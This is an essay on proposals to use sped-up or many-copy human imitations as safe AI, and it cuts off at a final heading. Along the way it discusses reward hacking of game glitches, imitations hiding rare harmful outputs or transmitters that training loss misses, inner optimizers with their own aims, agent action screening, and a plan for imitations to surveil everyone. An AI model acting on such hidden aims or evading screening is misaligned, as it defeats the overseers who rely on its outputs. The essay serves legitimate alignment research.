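# Sped-up or many-copy human imitations as a route to useful but safe AI

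## What was proposed, and by whom?

A human imitation is a machine-learning system that outputs what a chosen person or group would output in the same situation. Between 2015 and 2017, several researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as their operators intend, asked whether such a system could be both useful and safe. Paul Christiano was the first. They feared optimizing systems, which are trained to achieve results that score well by whatever means they find, including ones nobody wanted. An imitation of a careful and decent person (the reference human) should mostly do what that person does, and such people rarely try to seize power or deceive their employers.

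A human imitation could be useful even though the world already has people, because it is software. It might think faster than the person it imitates, and its owner might run many copies at once. A laboratory with one good imitation of an alignment researcher could perhaps get far more research done than its staff could manage, without building anything that pursues goals of its own.

### How a system learns to imitate

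The training data are situations paired with what a person did in them. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) use questions and answers as the example in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). One person has answered a large set of questions x₁, x₂, … xₙ with answers y₁, y₂, … yₙ, and the system must answer new questions the way that person would.

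The most common way to train such a model is to adjust it until it gives the recorded answers high probability. If p(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to answer y on meeting question x, training pushes up the sum

log p(y₁ | x₁) + log p(y₂ | x₂) + … + log p(yₙ | xₙ).

The logarithmic loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If a model gave the person's actual answer a probability of 0.5, its loss on that question is about 0.7. If it gave that answer a probability of 0.01, its loss is about 4.6. If the reference human is a doctor who orders a scan in seven out of ten cases that look alike, the model scores best by giving "scan" a probability of 0.7. It gains nothing by working out which choice is better for the patients and making it every time, so it copies the doctor's habits and mistakes along with her skill.

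Taylor and colleagues also discuss a method that trains one system to write answers that a second system can't distinguish from the human's. The first system learns only as much as the second can check. If the second can assess grammar but not content, the first may write grammatical answers that are wrong. Data collection can also continue after the system is in use. Christiano (2016) imagined an AI that gives each task to a human with 1% probability and otherwise does it as the human would have. The human's work provides new examples from the situations the system encounters.

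Reinforcement learning, the standard method of training for results, has a system try actions and strengthens those that earn reward. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to play video games from its score. If it finds a glitch that yields enormous scores, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the rest of the game, and a more capable program finds more glitches. A program trained to imitate a human player, however, earns no credit for a glitch that the player never used.

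The contrast is in what the system is scored on during training, and it doesn't rule out any particular algorithm. Christiano pointed out that a planning algorithm may help predict which plan a person will follow. His *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* discusses a 2004 method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng that uses reinforcement learning to search for behavior that a classifier can't tell from an expert's. Although reinforcement learning is an optimizer, the resulting behavior never outperforms the expert's and reproduces every quirk the classifier can measure.

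Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, argued that imitation was already a dominant way of training: object recognizers copy human labelers, translation systems copy translators, and transcription systems copy transcribers. He counted reinforcement learning and game-playing AI as the exceptions. He also thought that as the technology advanced, imitation would fail undramatically, by no longer working well enough, and developers would replace it or add something to it. The first stage of training a large language model now uses the same kind of score, but with text by a great many authors instead of one person's answers. Olteanu, DeVrio and Cheng (2025), who trace the aim of imitating people back to Alan Turing's imitation game, describe systems that simulate specific individuals as increasingly feasible.

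An imitation is different from an emulation, which is a copy of a person made by reproducing the workings of the brain. Both are software, so either could be copied or sped up to do more than an hour of a person's thinking in an hour of running time. Making an emulation requires scanning a brain and modeling it in enough detail that the model thinks. An imitation can be made from records of behavior with a learning algorithm, which takes far fewer resources but gives less reason to trust the result. A good emulation should react to a strange new situation as the person would, because it contains the machinery that produces the person's behavior. An imitation contains whatever machinery happened to fit the records, so its fidelity (how closely it matches the reference human) in situations outside those records is an open question.

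### From emulation to the copycat

The idea of using human imitations grew out of earlier discussion of emulations, and *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) marks the transition. It built on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal to define a powerful AI's goal as whatever a suitable process of reflection would arrive at, rather than writing the goal down directly. In Christiano's version, a hypothetical person with a powerful computer does the reflecting. He specified this person mathematically as the simplest model consistent with their observed inputs and outputs. This definition is based on behavior, but readers at the time mostly discussed it in terms of brain emulations, and one complained that creating an army of uploaded people to solve a problem was no substitute for solving it. Christiano did not think the scheme was adequate, but he thought it was the first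 precise statement of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

In the 2012 scheme, the imitated person exists only inside the definition of a goal, and a powerful optimizing system takes the actions. Christiano's later proposal removed the optimizing system and had the imitation itself act.

Christiano developed this on his blog about AI control, and Taylor and colleagues credit the underlying idea to a 2015 text of his. The plainest version is the "copycat" of his *Against mimicry*, an agent that predicts what its user would do in a situation and does it. To put the user in the AI's situation, Christiano proposed having the user operate the machine by remote control, so that the human's outputs have the same format as the AI's. The human will know things that the machine's sensors miss, so the copycat predicts the human's behavior from the readings it has. If the user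 is bad at the task, such as steering a robot arm, the copycat can imitate a user assisted by another AI that handles the basic motions.

He claimed that the copycat's advantage was that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". You could be quite confident that it would not devise an elaborate scheme to take over the world unless you would do so in its place, and the reasoning is short enough for anyone to follow. By this argument, the machine is as safe as the person it imitates but no safer, and only if the imitation is good.

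The best-known statement of the safety claim, that an imitator "never does anything you wouldn't do", comes from Christiano's *Against mimicry*. He concluded there that the claim does not hold for any system we could really train. Real machines can't match a person exactly, and the closest available match may be a bad one, such as a robot that copies only a person's failures at stacking blocks. Christiano judged imitation more sensible than it looks but seriously flawed. He thought it sensible to fall back on some form of maximization, but still worth spending time on repairing direct imitation.

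Christiano's *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning* makes a more modest claim, that even a system that fails to learn the desired behavior is unlikely to pursue an adversarial goal. The essay distinguishes a liberal learner, which infers what the expert wants and then pursues it by its own methods, from a conservative one, which tries to do at least as well as the expert according to every preference in some large class. The conservative learner has to stay close to what the expert does, so a human must be able to do a task in substantially the same way before the AI can. Christiano worked with the conservative version because he would not trust inferred values to judge policies very different from the expert's.

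Imitating humans appears to cap a system at human ability, and Christiano says this is why many safety researchers had ignored imitation. He proposed getting past this limit through amplification, which means building a more capable system out of many calls to a weaker one. An expert works with AI assistants, and a new system is trained to imitate the expert working with those assistants. The expert then gets the new system as an assistant, and the process repeats. He called this bootstrapping. According to Christiano's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, imitation would not yield very sophisticated behavior without it.

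In June 2016, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky described the idea in a dictionary entry, *Imitation-based agent* (Yudkowsky 2016). The entry contrasted the usual loop of an AI agent (observe, predict, act) with a system whose central loop is to output the closest match it can find to what a reference human would do. Yudkowsky wrote that such behavior is much easier to define within supervised learning, where a system learns from labeled examples, and that "maybe" it removes bad behavior that comes from having goals and that the reference human would clearly not show. He credited Christiano with inventing the idea and called it the base case of larger proposals for imitating humans who work with AIs.

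Taylor and colleagues had a different reason for considering imitation. They doubted that anyone could write down a fully aligned objective by hand, or be confident that a machine had learned the right one from data. One partial remedy is an AI that stops and consults a human whenever its training leaves the right action unclear. They asked what would happen if consulting a human became the whole objective, and proposed that the machine aim to act as a trusted human would have acted after some time to reflect. They argued that a system that optimized this objective correctly would do no worse than the trusted human would have done with the AI's capabilities.

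The proviso about correct optimization is important because a powerful system with this target might decide to perform brain surgery on the trusted human to learn what she would have done. Taylor and colleagues therefore posed the open problem of finding a measurable score for imitation that rises only when the imitation actually improves. Their target is also more demanding than the copycat's, which is to reproduce what people do. They wanted what a person would have done after reflection, and a record of ordinary behavior may not contain that.

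By January 2017, imitation had become the first step in a longer plan. In slides from that month, Christiano (2017) described a bootstrapping process that begins with an expert training a weak agent by imitation. His stated aim was to produce aligned versions of whatever AI systems work, because otherwise developers would have an incentive to skimp on alignment and unaligned AI would gain influence.

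### When speed and copies entered the argument

A reader who meets the proposal today will probably hear first about running imitations fast or in large numbers, but *Against mimicry* mentions neither. Christiano's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* comes closer. In it, a weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter one, and the human overseer can consult a new instance of the AI while judging the AI's last proposal. But this AI picks actions its overseer would approve of, which is related to imitation but not the same, and the extra instances are there to make the next system smarter. *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning* gives the expert a "collection of AI assistants", also as a way to exceed human ability. The target in Taylor and colleagues gives the human time to think but doesn't address how quickly a machine might do that thinking. Christiano also proposed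 replacing a human safety check with a prediction of the human's verdict, which saves time only on the check.

None of these texts argues that imitations are worth having because they can think faster than people and be run in large numbers. That argument appears to have stayed implicit until the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen stated it in *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019). Among his reasons for optimism were that imitations "could be run much faster than a human thinks" and that "we could make very many of them". He did not claim the idea as his own, and it was probably not new to anyone in the discussion. A critic of Christiano's scheme had already pictured copies of a starting agent that run for a day each, and copying and acceleration were familiar to anyone who had thought about emulations. Christiano had a reason not to emphasize them, because he was looking for systems smarter than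 people, and running more copies does not achieve that on its own.

Cohen's version is also the most concrete. The builders put a group of people in a house with a computer, show them images, videos and audio files, and let them respond at the keyboard. The system learns to imitate their keystrokes and treats everything between keystrokes as the situation. The group can consist of happy people who earnestly try to follow instructions. From the record, the system picks the single most probable model of how the household behaves. Once the builders are satisfied, they freeze the model, which ends the learning and makes it quick to run. Cohen assumed unlimited computing power for the learning stage and granted that a real project would need approximations. He thought running the frozen model would be safe if the record was long enough.

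Cohen also differed from Christiano on how the copies should work together. He understood Christiano's scheme as a fixed tree, in which each imitated person passes parts of a question down to further imitations. Cohen preferred something like a firm, with imitations as managers who assign resources and change who reports to whom when the work requires it.

### The work the imitations were meant to do

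Cohen asked whether imitations of people at computers could prevent anyone from building dangerous AI, either through global coordination with preventive policing or by establishing a "singleton", a single authority able to settle such matters for the whole world. Much of the work would be monitoring, and he roughly estimated that it would take about seven billion imitations, one to watch each living person. He conceded that someone would still have to convince all serious laboratories that running a superhuman AI was unconscionably dangerous and that they should stick to imitating humans.

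Commenters on his post suggested gentler uses. One liked the idea best as a way to imitate AI safety researchers "and let them go on to solve all the safety problems". Another had earlier considered using imitations to speed up philosophical progress, and had found difficulties there too. Christiano intended a more general use, with imitations as parts of a system that could do whatever work other AI would otherwise do.

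These jobs have quite different requirements. Research produces arguments and experiments that other people can inspect before acting on them. A mistake in policing the world does damage immediately, and an imitation in charge of surveillance has power that its reference human never held. Cohen answered that the operators would keep control through the rewards and information they provide, and that an imitation would have to be very unlike a person to rebel in a world where nearly everyone is content. The case for using imitations in alignment research rests on much weaker assumptions, which is a good reason to judge the proposal mainly on that job.

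Even there, the approach faces three doubts. An imitation may match the person it imitates in familiar situations but behave differently in the unfamiliar ones where safety matters most. An optimizing system may be built earlier, cost less or do the work better, and Taylor and colleagues already suspected that for complex tasks, training a machine to do engineering could be easier than training it to imitate an engineer. Human-level judgment may also not be good enough to solve alignment, no matter how fast the imitations run or how many copies there are.

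## How much work would extra speed and extra copies add?

We assume for now that an imitation works as well as its reference human would. Its owner can get more work from it by running it faster or by running more copies at once. In one month, a copy running at 100 times human speed does 100 months of thinking, or about 8.3 years. Together, 1,000 such copies do about 8,300 person-years.

That total can come from very different arrangements, because speed lengthens a single line of thought while copies only add more lines beside it.

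| Copies | Speed | Total thinking in a month | Consecutive thinking per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1× | about 8,300 person-years | 1 month |
| 1,000 | 100× | about 8,300 person-years | about 8.3 years |
| 10 | 10,000× | about 8,300 person-years | about 830 years |

In one month at 100 times human speed, an imitation would have just over eight calendar years of thinking time. Software needs no sleep or weekends, so all of those roughly 73,000 hours are usable. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 36 years, close to a whole career, to work that many hours. The comparison holds only if an imitation can make use of so much consecutive thought.

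For the same total amount of labor, extra speed is worth more than extra copies. A worker who is 1,000 times faster can do 1,000 separate jobs in turn as soon as 1,000 ordinary workers would finish them, and can also finish a proof 1,000 times sooner when each step depends on the one before, which the ordinary workers can't. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety group Redwood Research compares an AI company whose employees all work X times faster with one that has X times as many employees of the same skill and knowledge, and judges the larger staff "much less useful".

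### Time spent waiting

Some work doesn't go faster when the worker does. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the effect on the whole job. If a share w of the work stays at ordinary speed and the rest runs s times faster, the job as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s).

If a project takes a person 100 days, including ten spent waiting for an experiment to finish, an imitation that thinks 100 times faster would do the 90 days of thinking in 0.9 of a day but still wait ten days for the experiment. It would finish in 10.9 days, about 9.2 times faster than the person. Making the imitation ten times faster again would save less than one more day.

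The law reduces the gains most in the most extreme versions of the proposal. A participant in one online discussion of imitation imagined a trusted person called Bob running at a million times normal speed for a year, then returning a plan after a million years of thought. If one part in a thousand of Bob's work had to wait for an answer from the outside world, he would get through only about a thousand years' worth of work in that year.

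The amount of waiting would depend on the job. A mathematician can work with little outside input, but a researcher who trains AI models has to wait for the training runs, and anyone whose plan needs other people's agreement has to wait for those people to decide. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports examples from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, of things that no amount of intelligence can speed up, including finding out what a drug does over decades of use and reaching the date when the constitution allows an election.

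Safety measures can also cause delays. Christiano suggested that an AI pass 1 percent of its tasks to a human, to collect fresh examples. If a line of work stops until the human has finished, a 100-fold speed-up shrinks to about 50-fold, and a thousand copies working this way would keep about 500 people busy around the clock. Cohen considered a version of his scheme that calls in humans only when the system expects to learn a good deal from their answer. If it called them in for one action in a thousand, the speed-up would be about 91-fold, and Cohen expected the demand on people to fall as the system learned.

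Amdahl's law does assume that the worker keeps doing the job in the same way, which a sensible person wouldn't. Someone who thinks far faster than the experiments run would plan each one more carefully and run fewer. Redwood Research uses a formula that allows for this trade between labor and computing power:

research speed = (labor speed)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

Each quantity equals 1 at its present level. If employees work four times faster and computing power stays the same, research goes about 2.15 times faster. If they work 30 times faster, research goes about 6.5 times faster. Redwood offers the exponents as guesses and finds 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible for labor, which would put the gain from a 30-fold speed-up between about 2.8 and 10.8. It doesn't claim that the formula holds for much larger changes, so the 100-fold case is outside its range.

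The formula describes research into making AI more capable, which uses a lot of computing power. Alignment research that consists mostly of argument and proof should gain more from speed. Alignment research that consists of experiments on large models probably faces much the same limits as capability research, and those limits become tighter if a laboratory runs its imitations on the machines it needs for experiments.

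### Copies that make the same mistakes

Extra copies can work on other projects while one experiment finishes, but they help far less when a laboratory needs better judgment. Suppose the laboratory asks every copy to estimate the chance that a new training method is safe, and averages the answers. If the copies' errors were independent, most of them would cancel out. But copies of one mind share an education, favorite theories and any flaws that training introduced, so they will tend to be wrong in the same direction.

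Statistics puts a number on this. Let each copy's error have variance σ² (the average squared size of the error, if errors are zero on average), and let the errors of any two copies have correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of n copies then has an error variance of

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

Independent judges would bring the variance down to σ²/n. Comparing the two expressions shows that n copies are worth

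n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. A thousand copies with a correlation of 0.3 are therefore worth about 3.3. Ten copies would already be worth 2.7, and no number of copies can get past 1/r, which is 3.33 here. If a single copy's estimate is typically off by 10 percentage points, the average of a thousand is still off by about 5.5, whereas a thousand independent judges would bring the error down to about 0.3.

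The value 0.3 is only an illustration, because nobody has a faithful imitation to measure the correlation on. The correlation between one person's copies could easily be higher on questions where that person has a settled but mistaken view.

Imitating different people helps more than adding copies of one. Cohen's scheme allows this because the system learns from many households, and a label on each record lets the operators choose which household to imitate. Suppose ten people supply 100 copies each, with a correlation of 0.3 between copies of the same person and 0.05 between copies of different people. By the same arithmetic, the thousand copies are equivalent to about 13 independent judges. But the operators need ten people they trust and a large enough record of each.

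The averaging formula doesn't apply when the copies do different jobs, or when one success among many attempts is enough. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt at a problem has a 1 percent chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed 63 percent of the time, and at least one of 1,000 almost always will. This best case for copies assumes that the reference human could solve every problem. If half the problems need an idea that the reference human would never have, the success rate can't exceed 50 percent, however many copies try. The laboratory also has to recognize the successful attempt. Software can check a formal proof, but if copies write a thousand arguments that an AI is safe, no comparable test can pick out the one that is sound.

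In a recent experiment reported by The Next Web, nine AI agents worked in parallel on a research problem for 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000. They recovered 97 percent of the performance gap that the problem measured, while two people recovered 23 percent in a week. But 800 hours is about ten times what two people work in an ordinary week, and the agents may have been better or faster at this kind of task, so we can't infer from this comparison how much nine agents add to one. Extra attempts also help most when, as in this task, any agent can check its score after each attempt.

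### The cost of coordination and computing

A thousand copies of a good researcher would need to know who is doing what before they could work as a good research institute. If each copy spent one minute on an update from each of the others, a round of updates would take nearly 17 hours of its thinking time. Running every copy faster doesn't help, because the updates then arrive faster too. The usual solution is a hierarchy, which fits Cohen's preference for a firm with imitations as managers. With ten subordinates per manager, 1,000 workers need 111 managers on three levels. That is a modest overhead, but a discovery at the bottom has to pass through three summaries before anyone at the top learns of it.

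Copies have some advantages over human staff. They know one another's habits, they need no recruiting, and their owner can stop half of them and restart them later. However, they may all start with the same idea and duplicate one another's work. An imitation that reproduces the range of things its reference human might do will give varied answers, but someone still has to assign the copies different approaches.

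People have to check the work, unless the laboratory is willing to act on results that nobody has read. Suppose a person can check in one hour what an imitation produces in 100 hours of thinking. Each copy running at 100 times human speed would then need a reader around the clock, so a thousand copies would need about 4,200 people working 40-hour weeks. Few organizations have that many people able to judge alignment research.

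Running 1,000 copies at 100 times human speed produces as much thinking per hour as running 100,000 copies at human speed, and it takes roughly the same computing power. Adding copies is easier than adding speed, because a language model writes its text one piece at a time and each piece depends on the ones before. Extra chips can always run more copies, but there is a limit to how much they can shorten each step.

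The nine agents described by The Next Web cost about $22.50 an hour. At that rate, the month's work of 8,300 person-years, or about 73 million hours, would cost very roughly $1.6 billion. The true figure could be much lower, because an agent may do many hours' worth of human work in an hour of running time. Cohen observed in 2019 that training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a project that has just finished training its imitation would have machines free to run many copies.

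### How many imitations would be enough?

Cohen's figure of seven billion imitations, one for each living person, was more than he thought necessary, since he believed one watcher could realistically monitor ten people. That would require 700 million watchers at human speed. Surveillance suits copies unusually well because each watcher can work without waiting for the others. Speed can also reduce the number of copies needed, since a watcher at 100 times human speed could in principle follow 100 times as many people. On those assumptions, seven million fast copies would be enough, though they would need as much computing power as the 700 million slower ones.

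He also considered much lower numbers. He found it plausible that further discussion could convince him that 1,000 imitations would be enough to prevent dangerous AI. He suggested that starting with ten might even be enough, if they could earn money and spend it on computers to run more imitations. He was not yet prepared to defend any number low enough to make the plan clearly workable. Growing from ten imitations to 1,000 takes between six and seven doublings, and growing to seven billion takes more than 29. If the imitations needed six months to earn the money for each doubling, they would reach 1,000 in a little over three years and seven billion in almost fifteen.

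The computer scientist Wei Dai pressed Cohen on what the imitations would do. Watching everyone requires already having authority over everyone, and Dai wanted to know how that authority would come about. He asked how imitations with only human-level skill at hacking and phishing would overcome other people's defenses, how ten of them would earn money fast enough, and whether anyone could attempt this without starting a war that they might lose. Cohen's intuition was that a few dozen people could work out satisfactory details within a year. Dai was "pretty skeptical", though he said the same of every other approach to alignment and thought the idea might deserve a place among several. He also pointed out that less careful teams could put their own profits into growth, and Cohen conceded the point.

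I think Dai's questions should come before any argument about numbers, because an amount of labor means little unless we know what work it would be used for.

Nobody knows how many person-years of research the alignment problem requires, or how much of that research can be done in parallel.

### Evidence from present AI workers

No one has an imitation of a trusted person to test, but AI companies now run software workers in large numbers, which offer a check on estimates of how much work extra speed and copies would add. They provide little evidence about whether the proposal is safe, because their developers train them on text by many authors and then train them further to get results.

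The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports figures that Anthropic published in September 2026. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work that Anthropic measured. The company screens every action before an agent carries it out, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 actions. If a person spent five minutes on each blocked action, reviewing them all would occupy about eleven full-time employees. Automatic screening can therefore leave human overseers with far less work than reading everything would, but they have to trust the screen to pick out what they need to see.

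Anthropic's research has benefited much less than one might expect from the number of agents. METR, an independent organization that measures AI capabilities, spent eleven weeks examining the benefit. Its main result, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model said they thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered those answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), partly because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

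Both numbers could be roughly right. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with considerable uncertainty. Redwood Research assumes that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from research and the rest from larger training runs. Under Redwood's formula, these figures imply that AI contributed as much as if all Anthropic employees worked about 3.8 times faster. If the labor exponent is 0.3 instead of 0.55, that multiple rises to about 11, close to what the employees reported. Large gains in labor can therefore produce only a modest gain in progress if experiments are the main constraint. The public can't easily determine which exponent is right because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

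Because of Amdahl's law, a large speedup in coding can also have only a small effect on the whole job. If writing code is a third of the work behind a software release and AI makes it three times as fast, the release as a whole gets done only about 1.3 times as fast, as long as nothing else speeds up.

At Anthropic, contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what this implies for research. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, he found that a researcher's total output more than doubled in every model he tried. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. A reader of Kwa's note pointed out that if work other than coding used to take half of a researcher's time and nothing could replace it, useful code could at most double. Since merged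 code rose eightfold, either researchers can replace some of that other work with code, for example by testing ideas they would once have thought through, or much of the new code has little value. Redwood Research favors the second explanation, and guessed that even AI that wrote 90 percent of the code would make engineers less than twice as productive.

Experiments that assign AI tools at random don't have to rely on people's own sense of how much faster they work. In METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains a model. Some used Claude Opus 4.6 and others used the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched in about 4.4 hours what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This measures the advantage of a better assistant over an older one on a single task with a clear score,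 which is a favorable case.

Human review is already one of the places where extra output piles up. The Decoder reports that checking code has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. A faithful imitation of a trusted reviewer could take over some of that checking, and each copy may add more there than in any other role. This would work best if the reviewer and the worker imitated different people, because copies of the same person will tend to miss the mistakes they share.

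## How exact must an imitation be, and how exact can it get?

Those estimates assumed an imitation that works as well as its original. An inexact one can behave very badly even when it is the closest match by several natural measures, like the robot in *Against mimicry* that copies only a person's failures.

### The robot that always fails

A robot learns to stack blocks by watching a person. She succeeds in 95 percent of trials, taking about three seconds, and in the other 5 percent the pile collapses after the second block. The robot is too slow to match her successes exactly, but it could stack the blocks in ten seconds. It can also copy her failures almost exactly. Anyone who wanted the blocks stacked would choose the slow stacking over the more exact copy of her failures.

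| Measure | Robot always fails | Robot always stacks slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of doing what the person does in a given trial | 5% | 0% |
| KL divergence from robot to person | ln 20, about 3.0 | infinite |
| How often an ideal judge, seeing one trial, can tell robot from person | 97.5% | 100% |
| KL divergence from person to robot | infinite | infinite |

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. From robot to person, it is the sum over all behaviors a of

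robot(a) × ln( robot(a) / person(a) ).

The person fails 5 percent of the time, so a robot that always fails has a divergence of ln(1/0.05), or ln 20. The person never stacks slowly, so if the robot does, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. By the first three measures in the table, the best imitation is a robot that never stacks anything.

Ordinary supervised training minimizes the divergence in the other direction, from person to robot, which averages over what the person does. Here both robots get an infinitely bad score, because neither ever stacks quickly. The usual remedy is smoothing, which reserves a little probability for every behavior. If each behavior has a probability of at least one in a thousand, the robot that always fails still does better, with a score of about 6.4 against 6.7 for the slow one (lower is better). Most of each score comes from the fast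 stacking that neither robot can do, and slow stacking doesn't improve the score because the person never does it.

### Meeting the machine halfway

Christiano's fix was to change the demonstrations. If the person slows down to ten seconds, the robot can match both her successes and her failures exactly, and the divergence falls to zero in both directions.

*Mimicry and meeting halfway* turns this into a game between a human, an AI and a second AI, the evaluator. The human and the first AI both attempt the task, and the evaluator guesses which attempt was whose. The first AI tries to pass for the human. The human also tries to pass for the AI, but must always complete the task. Neither AI gains anything from results in the outside world, so only the human steers toward the goal.

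*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives the example of a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star, which the AI can't learn to do. The evaluator learns that anyone who collects a star is human. An AI that chases stars to fool the evaluator may score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score in other ways. So the human finds out what the evaluator has learned and stops collecting stars. The evaluator then has to find another difference, and the process repeats.

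The method can teach only what both the human and the AI can do in ways that the evaluator can't tell apart. If the human can only walk and the AI can only crawl, they have no shared way of moving, and the AI learns nothing. Christiano also assumed that the evaluator can distinguish success from failure, which is much easier with blocks than with alignment research. A researcher who limits herself to reasoning that the machine can follow may have to leave out the reasoning that made her worth imitating.

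Cohen thought this did no better than plain imitation, and possibly worse. In his view, a good enough approximation of ideal sequence prediction will learn every part of the person's behavior that it is capable of learning. The block robot shows what happens with too little data or a poor approximation. He called the complaint that we really want the robot to get the blocks stacked "just a wish for safe AGI".

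His reply works better for his own scheme than for robots. A computer can produce any keystroke, so the imitation can fall short only in choosing which keys to press, but that can be a serious failure. Suppose a mathematician answers a certain kind of question correctly 95 percent of the time, admits that she doesn't know 5 percent of the time, and is never wrong. A model learns to recognize these questions but can't do the mathematics, and can only narrow the answer to 100 equally likely candidates. It minimizes its training loss by saying "I don't know" 5 percent of the time and spreading the rest evenly over the 100 candidates. It is then right about 1 percent of the time and wrong about 94 percent of the time. More data and a better model would shorten the list of candidates, as Cohen expected, but until then the imitation usually gives wrong answers, which the mathematician never does.

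### What exactness buys

The case for requiring exact imitation comes from what Yudkowsky calls the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose you ask an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to train an AI to write one, because you can run the program, check that it solves cubes and count its steps. It is much harder to check that the program does nothing else. In Yudkowsky's example, the program also manipulates the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals, which a score for solving cubes can't detect.

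An exact imitation of an honest programmer avoids the problem without anyone inspecting the code. The program it writes has all the properties hers would have had, including the ones nobody thought to check. For example, it won't contain a hidden transmitter if she would never hide one. Yudkowsky considered this a new way around the usual failures of training for results, although he thought imitating a person exactly would be harder than outperforming them. He thought it was unclear how quickly the protection would fade as the imitation became less exact, and argued that this depends on the kind of error.

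He expected small errors in the output to destroy the protection quickly if something clever chose where to put them. One wrong character can open a security hole in a program. Such errors barely change the training loss when they are rare. If a model copies its reference human perfectly except for a one-in-a-million chance of substituting a harmful answer, its average loss rises by about a millionth.

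Comparing a bad model with the real person is also a slow way to catch it. Yudkowsky calculated that reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 against such a model would take about seven million human answers. In the scheme he was criticizing, each answer took a person a day, so the total would be about 19,000 years of one person's time. Christiano's best guess was that cleverer mathematics could reduce this to a constant number of samples per bad model.

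Yudkowsky was much less worried about an imitation that behaved exactly like Christiano but was five IQ points less intelligent. A slightly duller Christiano would be no more inclined to hide a transmitter. But the builders would have to know that this was the only difference, and they couldn't learn that from a good average score.

Passing for human offers no protection by itself, though it is probably the standard most people would think of first. It rules out only the differences that people can detect, and the hidden transmitter is dangerous because people don't notice it.

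Cohen was less worried about errors in an imitation's values. He didn't expect small or moderate errors to be catastrophic, because a model that was indifferent to human life would predict people very badly. He also argued that a model with slightly wrong values wouldn't represent how they differed from the person's, since a model that represented both sets of values would be more complicated than an accurate imitation. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that values might drift a little, but it doesn't address rare, harmful outputs, which barely reduce a model's predictive accuracy.

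Christiano agreed that exact imitation would solve the X-and-only-X problem, but he didn't think exact imitation was plausible and said his approach didn't depend on it. He wanted a more capable overseer, with some view of the imitation's internal reasoning, to spot actions chosen for their harmful side effects. He also wanted methods for finding the situations in which an imitation would behave worst. His imitations could then "mess up all over the place", as long as their mistakes made them less useful but not less safe. He said that if either of these proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his plan was doomed.

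That may be the more realistic plan, but it gives up the main attraction of an imitation, which is that operators can trust it simply because they trust the person. They would also have to trust the oversight and testing, which a developer of any other kind of AI would need too.

### Whether the learner can represent the person

Whether more data would eventually make an imitation exact depends partly on realizability, meaning that the true description of how the person behaves is among the hypotheses the learner can represent.

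If it is, the theory is encouraging. A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a starting probability and revises it as evidence arrives. If the true description starts with probability w, the learner's expected KL error, added up over all the predictions it ever makes, is at most

ln(1/w).

Suppose, for illustration, that describing a person takes a billion bits, so that w is 2 to the power of minus one billion. The total error is then at most about 700 million, which averages at most 0.001 per keystroke over 700 billion keystrokes. But someone who types 7.5 million keystrokes a year would need more than 90,000 years to type that many. A practical system has to start with a lot of knowledge about people in general, which makes w much larger.

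The version of Cohen's scheme that calls in humans when it expects to learn from them has a similar guarantee. If ε is the amount of expected learning that triggers a call, the KL error on any action the system takes alone is below

ε / (the probability it currently gives the true description).

If ε is 0.001 and the true description has a probability of 10 percent, the error is below 0.01. If that probability is one in a million, the limit on the error is 1,000, which is too high to be useful. If the true description isn't among the hypotheses, the error has no guaranteed limit.

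A learner in that position settles on the closest hypothesis it has, which may still be bad. The block robot has this problem because it cannot stack quickly. One participant in an online discussion of imitation argued that today's neural networks are too small to contain a model of a brain. Cohen replied to a related objection that an imitation has to model people only in the situations it will encounter. That makes the requirement much easier to meet for routine work, but it may not help much with research, where the situations that matter are new.

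The same participant thought larger networks would bring a different danger. A network large enough to represent the person may also be able to represent an optimizer that has its own aims and works out what the person would do. If that optimizer is simpler than the person, training may find it first. Another participant replied that the optimizer might need too much computation to be easier to find. A third observed that current language models seem to do the reverse, solving problems by imitating people who are solving problems. Nobody in the discussion named a concrete test that would show when this had changed.

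### How closely present systems match individuals

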